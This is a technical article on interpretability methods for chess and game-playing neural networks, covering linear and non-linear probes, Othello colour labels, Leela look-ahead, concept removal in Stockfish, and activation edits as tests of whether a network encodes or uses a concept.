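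A rough calculation shows why such a small layer is hard for a linear probe. Suppose each of the 768 combinations of piece and square has a random vector of length 1, and the layer adds up the vectors of the pieces on the board. A probe for the queen on d1 can use that queen's vector as its weights. The queen adds 1 to the probe's output, and in a space of 32 dimensions each of perhaps 25 other pieces adds or subtracts about 0.18. Together the other pieces typically shift the output by 0.88, so a probe with a threshold of 0.5 is wrong about 29% of the time. With 1,024 dimensions the typical shift is 0.16, and the probe is wrong less than 0.1% of the time. A fitted probe can do better than this, and an autoencoder doesn't choose its directions at random, but overlap between the vectors should matter much more in a narrow layer.

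The experiment shows that a linear probe's score can fall even when the network still encodes the concept, but not how often this happens in chess networks. Pálsson and Björnsson describe the set-up as somewhat contrived, and they chose it with Stockfish's small evaluation network in mind. AlphaZero and the Leela transformers have hundreds of activations for every square, which reduces the pressure to pack basic facts about the board tightly, although they also have many more features to store.

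### Black and white in Othello

The board game Othello provides the best-known case of an encoding that looked non-linear until researchers chose a better label. Two players, Black and White, place discs on an 8×8 board and flip any opposing discs they trap. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of Othello moves and probed it for whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly and non-linear ones did well, so they concluded that the network encoded the board non-linearly.

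Linear probes do much better with the labels "mine" and "yours" than with the old labels. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* reports accuracy by layer for an eight-layer network trained on random legal games. With the old labels, linear probes were between 74.9% and 75.8% accurate at every layer. With "mine" and "yours", accuracy rose from 90.8% after the first layer to 99.5% after the sixth.

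The old labels, black or white, are an exclusive-or of two features. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be 1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black when m × t is 1 and white when it is −1. A linear probe can recover m and t separately but cannot multiply them, just as it cannot compare the colours of two bishops.

This also explains why the old score barely changes from layer to layer. The game starts with four discs and each move adds one, so slightly more than half of the squares are occupied on average. A probe that recognises every empty square but guesses the colour of each disc would be right on the empty squares, about 47% of the board, and on about half of the remaining 53%. Its score would be about 73%, close to what the study found at every layer.

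The non-linear probes in the original study detected information that was there, but the exclusive-or came from the researchers' choice of label. The network did not need to compute a disc's absolute colour, because the rules for a legal move depend only on whether each disc belongs to the player to move or the opponent. When a non-linear probe does well and a linear one does badly, it is therefore worth looking for a related concept that the linear probe can read. One way to search is to split the positions by a simple feature, such as whose turn it is. In Othello, a linear probe fitted only to positions with Black to move would have worked with the old labels, because t is constant in those positions.

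### Leela's move two turns ahead

A non-linear probe gives much stronger evidence that a network encodes a concept when the probe could not have worked out the answer itself. Jenner and colleagues tested whether the 15-layer Leela transformer, when choosing a move, also represents the move it will play after the opponent's reply. They call this the third move because they count each player's turn as a move.

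They began with 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess, each with a single winning move and a known best continuation. They kept the ones that Leela solves and a weaker version of Leela doesn't, which left 22,500. The probe predicts the square t₃ where the third move ends, given the square t₁ where the first move ends:

P(t₃ = s | t₁) = softmax over s of (U h_s) · (V h_t₁) + c

Here h_s and h_t₁ are the activations at squares s and t₁, U and V are fitted matrices, c is a constant, and softmax turns the 64 totals into probabilities. This probe is bilinear. With the activations at t₁ held fixed, it is a linear probe on every other square, and its weights depend on those fixed activations.

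The formula copies how an attention head compares two squares. One head in Leela seems to carry information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. In 29.8% of the puzzles, the link between these two squares was the strongest of that head's 4,096 links. Jenner and colleagues therefore chose a probe that can do one multiplication of the kind the network performs in a single step.

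The probe's accuracy peaked at 92% after layer 12, with an error of about 1 point. On a copy of Leela with random weights, it was only 15%. Guessing among 64 squares would give less than 2%, so the untrained copy provides some information, but far too little to explain the 92%. A small probe could do the entire bishop calculation from the raw board, but this probe would have to find a winning line of play, which a single multiplication can't do. The trained network must therefore have done most of the computation.

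The 92% applies to hard puzzles that Leela solves, where there is a clear best line, and may not hold for ordinary positions. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, often because the player has sacrificed a piece there. The result also doesn't show that an ordinary linear probe would have failed.

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended the test to the fifth and seventh moves, with probes that the paper describes as linear. Accuracy fell with distance and was low for the seventh move, but remained above that of a random network. Accuracy also rose through most of the layers, then dropped sharply at the last one. Cruz suggests that the policy and value heads rely on the next move and need little information about later ones, so a low score in the last layer does not necessarily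 mean that Leela never looked ahead.

### The dispute over probe capacity

Researchers have argued for years about how powerful a probe should be. The case for simple probes starts from Hewitt and Liang's observation that if a layer preserves all the information in its input, a sufficiently flexible probe with enough data can learn any task from it. For example, the board determines whether there is a mate threat, so a large enough probe could learn to detect mate threats itself, and its score would not show whether the network detects them.

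Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict which word another word depends on grammatically. A probe with one hidden layer was 92.3% accurate, and a bilinear probe was 89.0% accurate. On a control task with arbitrary answers, the hidden-layer probe reached 93.0% and the bilinear probe only 82.4%, so the hidden-layer probe's 3.3-point gain on the real task may come from its greater capacity.

Supporters of complex probes reply that neural networks are non-linear too. If the next layer can extract a concept with a multiplication or a hidden unit, the concept is available to the network, and it seems arbitrary to rule out the same operation in a probe. Another argument comes from information theory. Voita and Titov explain that the average number of bits a probe saves can never exceed the mutual information between activations and labels. Every probe therefore gives a lower bound on what the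 layer contains, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. On this view, deliberately using a weaker probe produces a worse estimate. Pálsson and Björnsson count Pimentel and colleagues, whose objection to control tasks came up earlier, among the advocates of complex probes.

Their own results for Stockfish only weakly favour neural probes. The correlation between probe scores and playing strength was 0.69 for the linear probe, 0.73 for the neural probe and 0.68 for decision trees. With six concepts, such small differences could easily be chance, and the decision trees did no better than the linear probe despite being more flexible. The autoencoder supports their position much better.

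Control tasks can also be misleading. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that prompts a language model. The probe scored 74.48% on the control task, only about 20 points below its score on the real task, which would make it the least selective probe in the study. Other tests in the study contradicted this. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that activations cannot encode information about random tags. Because each word always has the same random tag, activations that identify the word also largely encode its tag.

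The two sides are partly answering different questions, since complex probes are better at finding out whether information has survived, and simple probes are better at finding out whether the network has put it into a convenient form. Supporters of complex probes are right that a low score from a linear probe alone can't show whether the information has survived. But if a neural probe succeeds, Hewitt and Liang's objection applies fully, and only baselines with the same neural probe can meet it. A smaller neural probe is a middle way. When Hewitt and Liang cut their neural probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, its accuracy on part-of-speech tags barely changed, from 97.3% to 97.2%, while its accuracy on the control task dropped from 92.8% to 80.6%.

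Neither kind of probe can show that a network relies on what it encodes. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses a stricter standard, under which a feature represents something only if it also plays a causal role in the network's behaviour.

*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (Nagar and Tan, 2026) shows how hard it is to interpret a small gain from a non-linear probe. Nagar and Tan trained language models to play noughts and crosses and probed them for the strategic situation, such as a guaranteed win or a threat that the player must block. They scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random position with a given label above a random one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Before this training, a linear probe at the middle layer of their best model scored 0.686 and a neural probe scored 0.75.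 After it, the scores were 0.684 and 0.73.

They also shuffled the labels 999 times and refitted a probe each time. The highest score on shuffled labels was 0.56, against 0.650 on the real ones. But this test used another linear probe, so it shows that the linear signal is real but does not directly test the neural probe's gain of about 0.05.

Repeating the test with the neural probe wouldn't settle the matter. Nagar and Tan argue that the shuffled scores address probe capacity, because a probe that could fit anything would also do well on shuffled labels. But on held-out positions, even an extremely flexible probe scores at chance when the labels are random, so shuffling can't show whether a probe has itself combined simple facts about the board. Testing that would require comparing the neural probe with an identical one on the nine squares of the raw board. If the raw-board probe did at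 least as well, the extra 0.05 would be no evidence that the model had worked out the strategic situation.

### What to do after a low linear score

The following steps assume that the researcher has already checked for an excessive sparsity penalty, poor labels and too few positions.

1. Probe the later layers. Because later layers cannot recover lost information, a high linear score further on proves that the information was still somewhere in the earlier layer, although perhaps on other squares or tokens than the probe was reading.

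2. Split the positions by a simple feature and fit a linear probe to each group. Good candidates are the side to move and any ingredient of the concept. If we split the bishop positions by the colour of White's bishop, the concept in each group depends only on the colour of Black's bishop, and a linear probe can read it perfectly. A large improvement supports a linear encoding of the ingredients and may point to a better label. It doesn't show that the network combines them.

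3. Fit a small non-linear probe, starting from the linear probe's weights. This guards against the problem that Lomasov and colleagues ran into, where a neural probe scored below a linear one that it could have copied. Fit the same kind of probe to the raw board and to an untrained copy of the network, and compare the results using the table below.

4. If the non-linear probe does well only on the trained network, test the intermediate features. For a mate threat, these might include which squares around the king are under attack. If a probe that receives only these features does equally well, the network may have computed the features and left the last step to the probe. If the layer adds a lot, the case for a non-linear encoding of the concept itself is stronger.

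5. If the non-linear probe fails as well, try to rebuild the board from the layer, as the autoencoder does. A decoder that recovers every piece, along with any other facts that the label depends on, rules out a loss of information, however badly the probes for the concept did. If it fails to recover the pieces that matter, even with a larger decoder and more positions, a loss becomes more likely.

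| Non-linear probe on the layer | Same probe on the raw board and untrained network | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The layer has kept the information, but the probe may have done the combining |
| High | Low | The trained network did much of the work and encodes the result non-linearly |
| Low | High | The layer has lost the information or made it harder to extract |
| Low | Low | Neither explanation, because the probe may be too weak or the position may not determine the label |

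For a concept that is already linear on the raw board, such as the piece-count differences that fade in AlphaZero's later layers, the baseline will always be high. A high score from a non-linear probe would then be enough to show that the information had survived. A low score would suggest that the information had been lost, and the evidence would be stronger if the score stayed low as the researcher added hidden units and training positions. It would never be conclusive, since a larger probe might still succeed.

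## Testing whether a network uses or needs a concept

A probe score measures how well a researcher can extract a concept from a layer. It doesn't show whether the network uses the concept, meaning that its output depends on the activations that encode it, or needs the concept, meaning that the network would play worse without it.

A linear probe can read a concept that the network doesn't use. If a network encodes every pawn's square, a probe can count the pawns on dark squares, even if no later layer computes that number. A network can also use a concept on which a linear probe scores low, such as one encoded as an exclusive-or. And it can use a concept without needing it, if it has another way to find the same move or if search corrects its mistakes.

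According to *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), probes mainly support the claim that information is present, while interventions mainly support the claim that the network uses it. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports two cases in which the methods gave different results. In Chameleon-7B, a model of text and images, probe scores were at their ceiling in every layer, but interventions had an effect only in some layers. The high probe scores are not very surprising, because the probe only had to tell spatial puzzles from logical ones, which probably differ in wording. In another model, BAGEL, a concept was readable in only part of the network, and shifting activations along a single direction had no effect.

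One way to test for use is to delete what the probe reads. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes how Elazar and colleagues did this in language models. They found a concept's direction with a linear probe, removed it from the activations and measured how much the model's performance changed. For a probe with weights w, the edited activations are

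z′ = z − (w·z / w·w) w

The probe then gives the same total for every position, so it can no longer distinguish between them. The researcher fits a new probe to what remains and repeats the procedure until no linear probe works.

Pálsson and Björnsson point out that later layers can partly recover the concept, because the procedure removes only linear information. They also note that a probe may rely on features that merely accompany the concept, and that deleting those can damage the network in other ways. A low probe score creates a more basic problem. The probe has identified almost nothing to delete, so unchanged play would show very little about whether the network needs the concept.

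### Retraining Stockfish without a concept

Pálsson and Björnsson tested whether a network needs a concept by keeping that concept out of its training data. They trained one regular evaluation network for Stockfish 15.1 on positions generated by Leela. They then trained six restricted networks on the same data, each without the positions that showed one concept. Each exclusion removed less than 14% of the data. Each restricted network played 9,000 games against the regular one, 3,000 at each of three search depths.

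| Concept missing from training | Score against the regular network | Elo loss |
|---|---|---|
| Only one side has a queen | 45.51% | 31.6 ± 3.8 |
| Only one side has a bishop pair | 46.91% | 21.7 ± 3.6 |
| Only one side has a rook pair | 48.33% | 11.7 ± 3.4 |
| Only one side has a knight pair | 48.57% | 10.0 ± 3.8 |
| One bishop each, on opposite colours | 49.04% | 6.7 ± 3.3 |
| Exactly five pawns on dark squares | 49.74% | 1.8 ± 3.3 |

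The researchers made up the last concept as one that should not matter, and its loss is not statistically significant. The order of the others largely agrees with chess books, in which a bishop pair is worth much more than a knight pair.

The researchers approximated each network's evaluation by a weighted sum of the differences in piece counts to see what the restricted networks had not learned. Dividing the queen's weight by the pawn's gives the value of a queen in pawns. The network trained without positions where only one side had a queen valued queens at about half a pawn less. The one trained without bishop-pair advantages undervalued the second bishop, and the one trained without knight-pair advantages overvalued the second knight. Leaving out rook-pair advantages barely changed the value of the second rook.

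The experiment therefore measures how much a network needs examples of a concept, which is not quite the same as needing the concept. A network that has never seen a rook-pair advantage may still judge one fairly well by adding the rooks' values. A small loss can mean that the concept is unimportant or that the network worked out its value from other positions. The games also included search, which may have made up for some bad evaluations. Pálsson and Björnsson acknowledge that removing positions can also remove other useful concepts that tend to occur in them.

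### How well probe scores predicted the losses

The researchers fitted a linear probe, decision trees and a neural probe to the second layer of every network. They compared the Elo losses with three measures: the score on the regular network, the drop in score from the regular to the restricted network, and the difference in score between the regular network and an untrained one. The table gives the correlation for each measure. The number in brackets is the average error, in Elo points, of a formula that predicted each concept's loss from the other five.

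| Probe | Score on the regular network | Drop after removal | Difference from an untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.69 (9.61) | 0.83 (5.68) | 0.64 (10.48) |
| Decision trees | 0.68 (9.77) | 0.87 (5.83) | 0.67 (10.15) |
| Neural | 0.73 (8.84) | 0.92 (3.68) | 0.72 (8.90) |

Predicting each concept's effect from the linear probe's score on the regular network gave an average error of 9.61 points. This is only slightly better than the 10.2-point error from ignoring the probes and predicting that each concept's effect equals the average of the other five. For example, the bishop and knight pairs had nearly identical probe scores, but the bishop pair's effect was more than twice as large. Subtracting the untrained network's score from the probe score didn't help either.

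The drop in probe score after removing a concept from training worked much better as a test. Scores fell clearly for queens and bishop pairs but stayed about the same for the less important concepts, so a probe can read some concepts just as well in a network that never saw them in training. This makes sense for a knight pair, since knights are easy to count in any network that keeps track of them.

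The drop is of limited use for predicting playing strength, because measuring it requires a retrained network, and a researcher who has one can let it play instead. The correlations are also based on only six concepts. The correlation of 0.69 has an approximate 95% confidence interval of −0.28 to 0.96, so it is compatible with no relationship. The interval for 0.92 is about 0.43 to 0.99, which is good evidence of some relationship.

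### Moving activations along a probe's direction

Retraining takes a lot of compute, so researchers more often edit the activations of a trained network. A linear probe's weights form a direction, and moving the activations along it raises or lowers the probe's output. If the network's output then changes as it would if the concept had changed, the network probably uses something along that direction.

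Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, tested this on a 12-layer chess language model. It reads a game as a list of squares, such as "e2, e4", and its top choice is legal 99.9% of the time. For each test, they took the piece that the model most wanted to move and tried to delete it from the model's internal board. They did this by subtracting the probe's direction for that piece on that square:

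z′ = z − 0.5 × ‖norm(z)‖ × w/‖w‖

Here norm(z) stands for the activations after the model's normalisation step, so every edit is half as long as the normalised activations. The researchers then added up the probability that the model gave to moves that would be legal without the piece. The percentages are therefore averages of this total probability, not the share of edits that succeeded.

With no edit, the model already gave 41.0% of its probability to such moves, since some of its alternatives used other pieces. Edits with the linear probes raised this to 88.8%. Edits with probes based on sparse autoencoders, the feature-finding tool used earlier on Maia-2, left it at about 41%. As a control, Davis and colleagues added random vectors of the same length. The model's top choice stayed the same 98.75% of the time with the random vectors, but only 0.05% of the time with the linear-probe edits.

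In one example, the game began 1.e4 d5, and the model gave 75.8% to capturing on d5. The researchers edited four squares at once, so that Black's pawns seemed to be on d7 and e5 instead of d5 and e7. In that position, White's e-pawn would have no legal move. After the edit, the model gave almost no probability to moving the e-pawn and 76% to moving the d-pawn.

These results are strong evidence that the model uses its linear representation of the board. The autoencoder edits failed, but the autoencoder-based probes were also much worse at reading the board. Someone who had only those probes might have concluded that the model neither encodes the board well nor uses it. So when a probe scores low, a failed edit along its direction adds little evidence that the model doesn't use the concept, because the direction may be wrong.

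A high probe score doesn't guarantee a successful edit either. In the January 2026 preprint of *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, probes were most accurate in layers 7 and 8, but edits worked best in layers 3 to 7. The researchers suggest that edits fail in the earliest layers because the model has not yet encoded the board there, and in late layers because it has already used the information.

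A successful edit also doesn't prove that the network uses exactly the direction the probe found. *MetaOthello* (2026) describes transformers trained on several variants of Othello. Edits with a probe fitted to one variant worked nearly as well on another, even when the two probes' directions were only moderately similar. If the cosine between two directions is 0.6, a shift along one also moves the activations 60% as far along the other, which may be enough for the edit to work. A change in the output also may not be specific to the concept. In *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence*, the placebo direction had a larger effect than the pin direction.

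### Reading each layer's preferences from its moves

Another approach avoids probes by examining which moves each layer favours and how those moves would change a concept. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* does this for Leela with a version of the logit lens. The method removes the later layers' contributions but keeps their normalisation steps, then passes the activations of all 64 squares to the policy head to get a full set of move probabilities for each layer. Used as a chess engine, layer 5 has a rating of 993, layer 10 reaches 1082, and the complete network reaches 2268.

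For a concept c, such as Stockfish's score for king safety, a layer's preference is the average change in c over its moves:

preference = Σ p(m) × [c(after m) − c(before m)]

Suppose a layer assigns 70% probability to a move that improves king safety by 20 hundredths of a pawn and 30% to one that worsens it by 10. Its preference for king safety is 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 10 = 11 hundredths of a pawn. All layers are tested on the same positions, so a difference between two layers' preferences must come from the probabilities they assign to moves.

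Leela's early and middle layers favored moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. The late layers increasingly favored moves that protect Leela's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. This shift sometimes makes Leela's play worse. In 8,648 hard puzzles, which the study calls forgotten puzzles, a middle layer ranked the winning move first but the final output didn't. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of these puzzles, and Leela plays a quiet move instead in 68.3%.

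To test whether the preference for safety caused the forgetting, the researchers computed the direction in activation space that most increases this preference and moved the activations the opposite way. The best setting, which reduced the weight on the opponent's threats at layer 13, recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the solve rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, with 519 newly solved and 129 newly failed. Random directions helped much less. The causal tests cover only one Leela network, but they show, without using a probe for safety, that Leela's moves depend on something closely related to it.

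A preference near zero would be much harder to interpret. A network might improve king safety when under attack and neglect it when attacking, and the two could cancel out in the average. A preference can also arise indirectly, since a layer that favors quiet moves will also tend to favor king safety. The formula covers only one move, so a sacrifice counts as a loss even when it leads to mate. Like any use of the logit lens, the method also misses features that the policy head doesn't use, as Litman notes.

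Bad moves also don't show that a network lacks a concept. In forgotten puzzles, which Leela failed to solve, a probe could still find its planned follow-up to the winning move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles it solved. Jiao and colleagues greatly improved Maia-2's moves at low ratings by retraining only its policy head, which suggests that the rest of the network already contained the information needed for better moves.

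### Features behind the probe and features behind the output

If a network encodes a concept but doesn't act on it, the internal features behind the probe's answer may differ from those behind the network's output. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, looked for this difference in two small language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. For each prompt, they traced which features contributed to the probe's output and which contributed to the model's next token. They then switched off either the features in only one set or those in both.

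The table shows the results for Gemma. The toxicity probe's total was 102.5 before any intervention, and the truthfulness probe's was 41.9.

| Features switched off | Toxicity: probe's total | Toxicity: next token changed | Truthfulness: probe's total | Truthfulness: next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only behind the probe | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Only behind the next token | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
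| Behind both | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

When Palit and colleagues removed the features that contributed only to the next token, that token changed in 92% to 100% of cases for all four concepts tested, while the probe's total hardly changed. They conclude that encoding a concept and producing output rely on largely separate features. But in Gemma, 46% to 60% of the features behind each probe also contributed to the next token, and for truthfulness these shared features mattered most to the probe, so the two sets seem to be less separate than they conclude.

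The test also covers only one token. A model can detect an insult without needing that information to predict the next word, and still use it later in the sentence. Similarly, a chess network might detect a fork but find a better move elsewhere. To rule out that a network uses a concept, a researcher would need to test it on positions where the concept should affect the move.

Redundancy can also hide a network's use of a concept. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied a position in which a Leela network could mate by capturing on h7 with its queen, supported by a bishop on d3. Three features in different layers carried information about the bishop to the h7 square. Blocking this transfer in all three lowered the probability of the mating move only from 28.8% to 23.4%, while subtracting each feature at twice its strength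 lowered it to 0.7%. The researchers attribute the weak effect of removing any single feature to similar features in other layers. However, subtracting a feature at twice its strength reverses it, which may put the network in a state that no real position produces.

### What would support real absence

No single test can show that a network lacks a concept, because each test can miss a concept for different reasons. The evidence is much stronger if several kinds of probe fail to find the concept, the same probes find a comparable concept, and the network plays the same way whether or not the concept holds in the position. No chess study appears to have combined all three.

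Researchers should use at least one linear probe and one neural probe, since a linear probe can miss information that a network keeps, as the autoencoder experiment showed. They should also add positions until the scores stop rising. Agreement between different methods helps to identify the cause of a low score. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) discusses a chess language model in which linear probes fell below an F1 score of 0.95 on 6 of 15 strategy concepts. Sparse dictionaries, which find features without using labels, also did worst on those concepts. This suggests that the model encodes them weakly, though a poorly defined concept could also lower the scores of both methods.

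A control concept shows that the probing procedure can succeed. In the noughts-and-crosses models of Nagar and Tan, probes perfectly identified whose turn it was, how far the game had progressed and whether a move was legal, but did much worse on the strategic situation. Those successes rule out broken activations or a faulty fitting procedure, but they don't show that the probes could have found the strategic situation, because whose turn it is can be read almost directly from the prompt. A better control would have the same share of positive examples as the tested concept and be about as hard to predict from the raw board. For opposite-coloured bishops, a control could be whether the two bishops are on opposite wings, which is also an exclusive-or of two simple facts.

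If probes for the control concept also score low, the network may encode neither concept, or the probes may be too weak. To test the probes, a researcher can add a small vector to the activations whenever the concept holds, and find the smallest vector that clearly raises the score. The size of that vector is an upper limit on the signal the probes could have missed, at least for signals of the same form.

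### Matched positions

The last piece of evidence comes from pairs of positions that differ in the concept and as little else as possible. In the position with the mate on h7, Lin and colleagues removed White's pawn on g2, which has nothing to do with the mate, and the probability of the mating move rose from 28.8% to 91.7%. When they left the pawn on the board but switched off a feature that detects it, the probability rose to 90.6%. The results are so close that the feature very probably explains the pawn's effect, at least in this position.

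To test for absence, a researcher would look for pairs in which the output stays the same. Changing a concept usually changes other things too, so a single pair is rarely enough. For opposite-coloured bishops, four positions work better. Take an endgame with one bishop each and move either bishop, or both, to a neighbouring square of the other colour. If E is the network's evaluation in log-odds, the effect of the concept is

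[E(light, light) + E(dark, dark) − E(light, dark) − E(dark, light)] / 2

If the network judges each bishop's square separately, the average evaluation for matching colours minus the average for opposite colours is zero. For example, evaluations of 0.9 and 0.6 for matching colours and 0.7 and 0.8 for opposite colours give 0.75 − 0.75 = 0. Evaluations of 0.9 and 0.8 for matching colours and 0.5 and 0.4 for opposite colours give 0.85 − 0.45 = 0.4, so the network's evaluation depends on the combination of square colours. Moving a bishop also changes what it attacks, so the researcher should average over many endgames and check that large effects in opposite directions don't cancel out.

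The number of positions tested limits what a null result can show. If the top move stays the same in all of 100 pairs, the true rate of change could still be as high as 3%, compared with about 0.3% for 1,000 pairs. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) tested a chess model that has four internal slots for unwritten "thoughts". On 100 chess positions, only one way of disturbing these thoughts had a significant effect. Because that sample was too small to distinguish a small effect from none, the researchers repeated the tests on 1,000 positions and found that filling the thoughts with a meaningless placeholder harmed the model's performance. Comparing all the move probabilities and the evaluation also helps, since both can change while the top move stays the same.

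Unchanged output would show only that the network doesn't use the concept in those positions. The network might still encode the concept, so the probes have to fail as well. The researcher should also switch off search, because search can find the consequences of a concept that the network ignores.

Having exactly five pawns on dark squares is probably the closest published example of a concept that a network lacks. It had the lowest probe scores in Pálsson and Björnsson's experiment, and leaving it out of training caused no measurable loss of strength. But the low linear score could also reflect the limits of the probe, which can count the pawns on dark squares but cannot separate five from both four and six with a single threshold. Matched positions could help decide between these explanations. Advancing a pawn one square changes the colour it stands on, so a researcher could compare the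 network's evaluation with five pawns on dark squares to the average of its evaluations with four and six. If there were no difference across thousands of positions, and neural probes did no better on the network's activations than on the raw board, the network would very likely have no feature for "exactly five", even though the square of every pawn could still be read perfectly from those activations.
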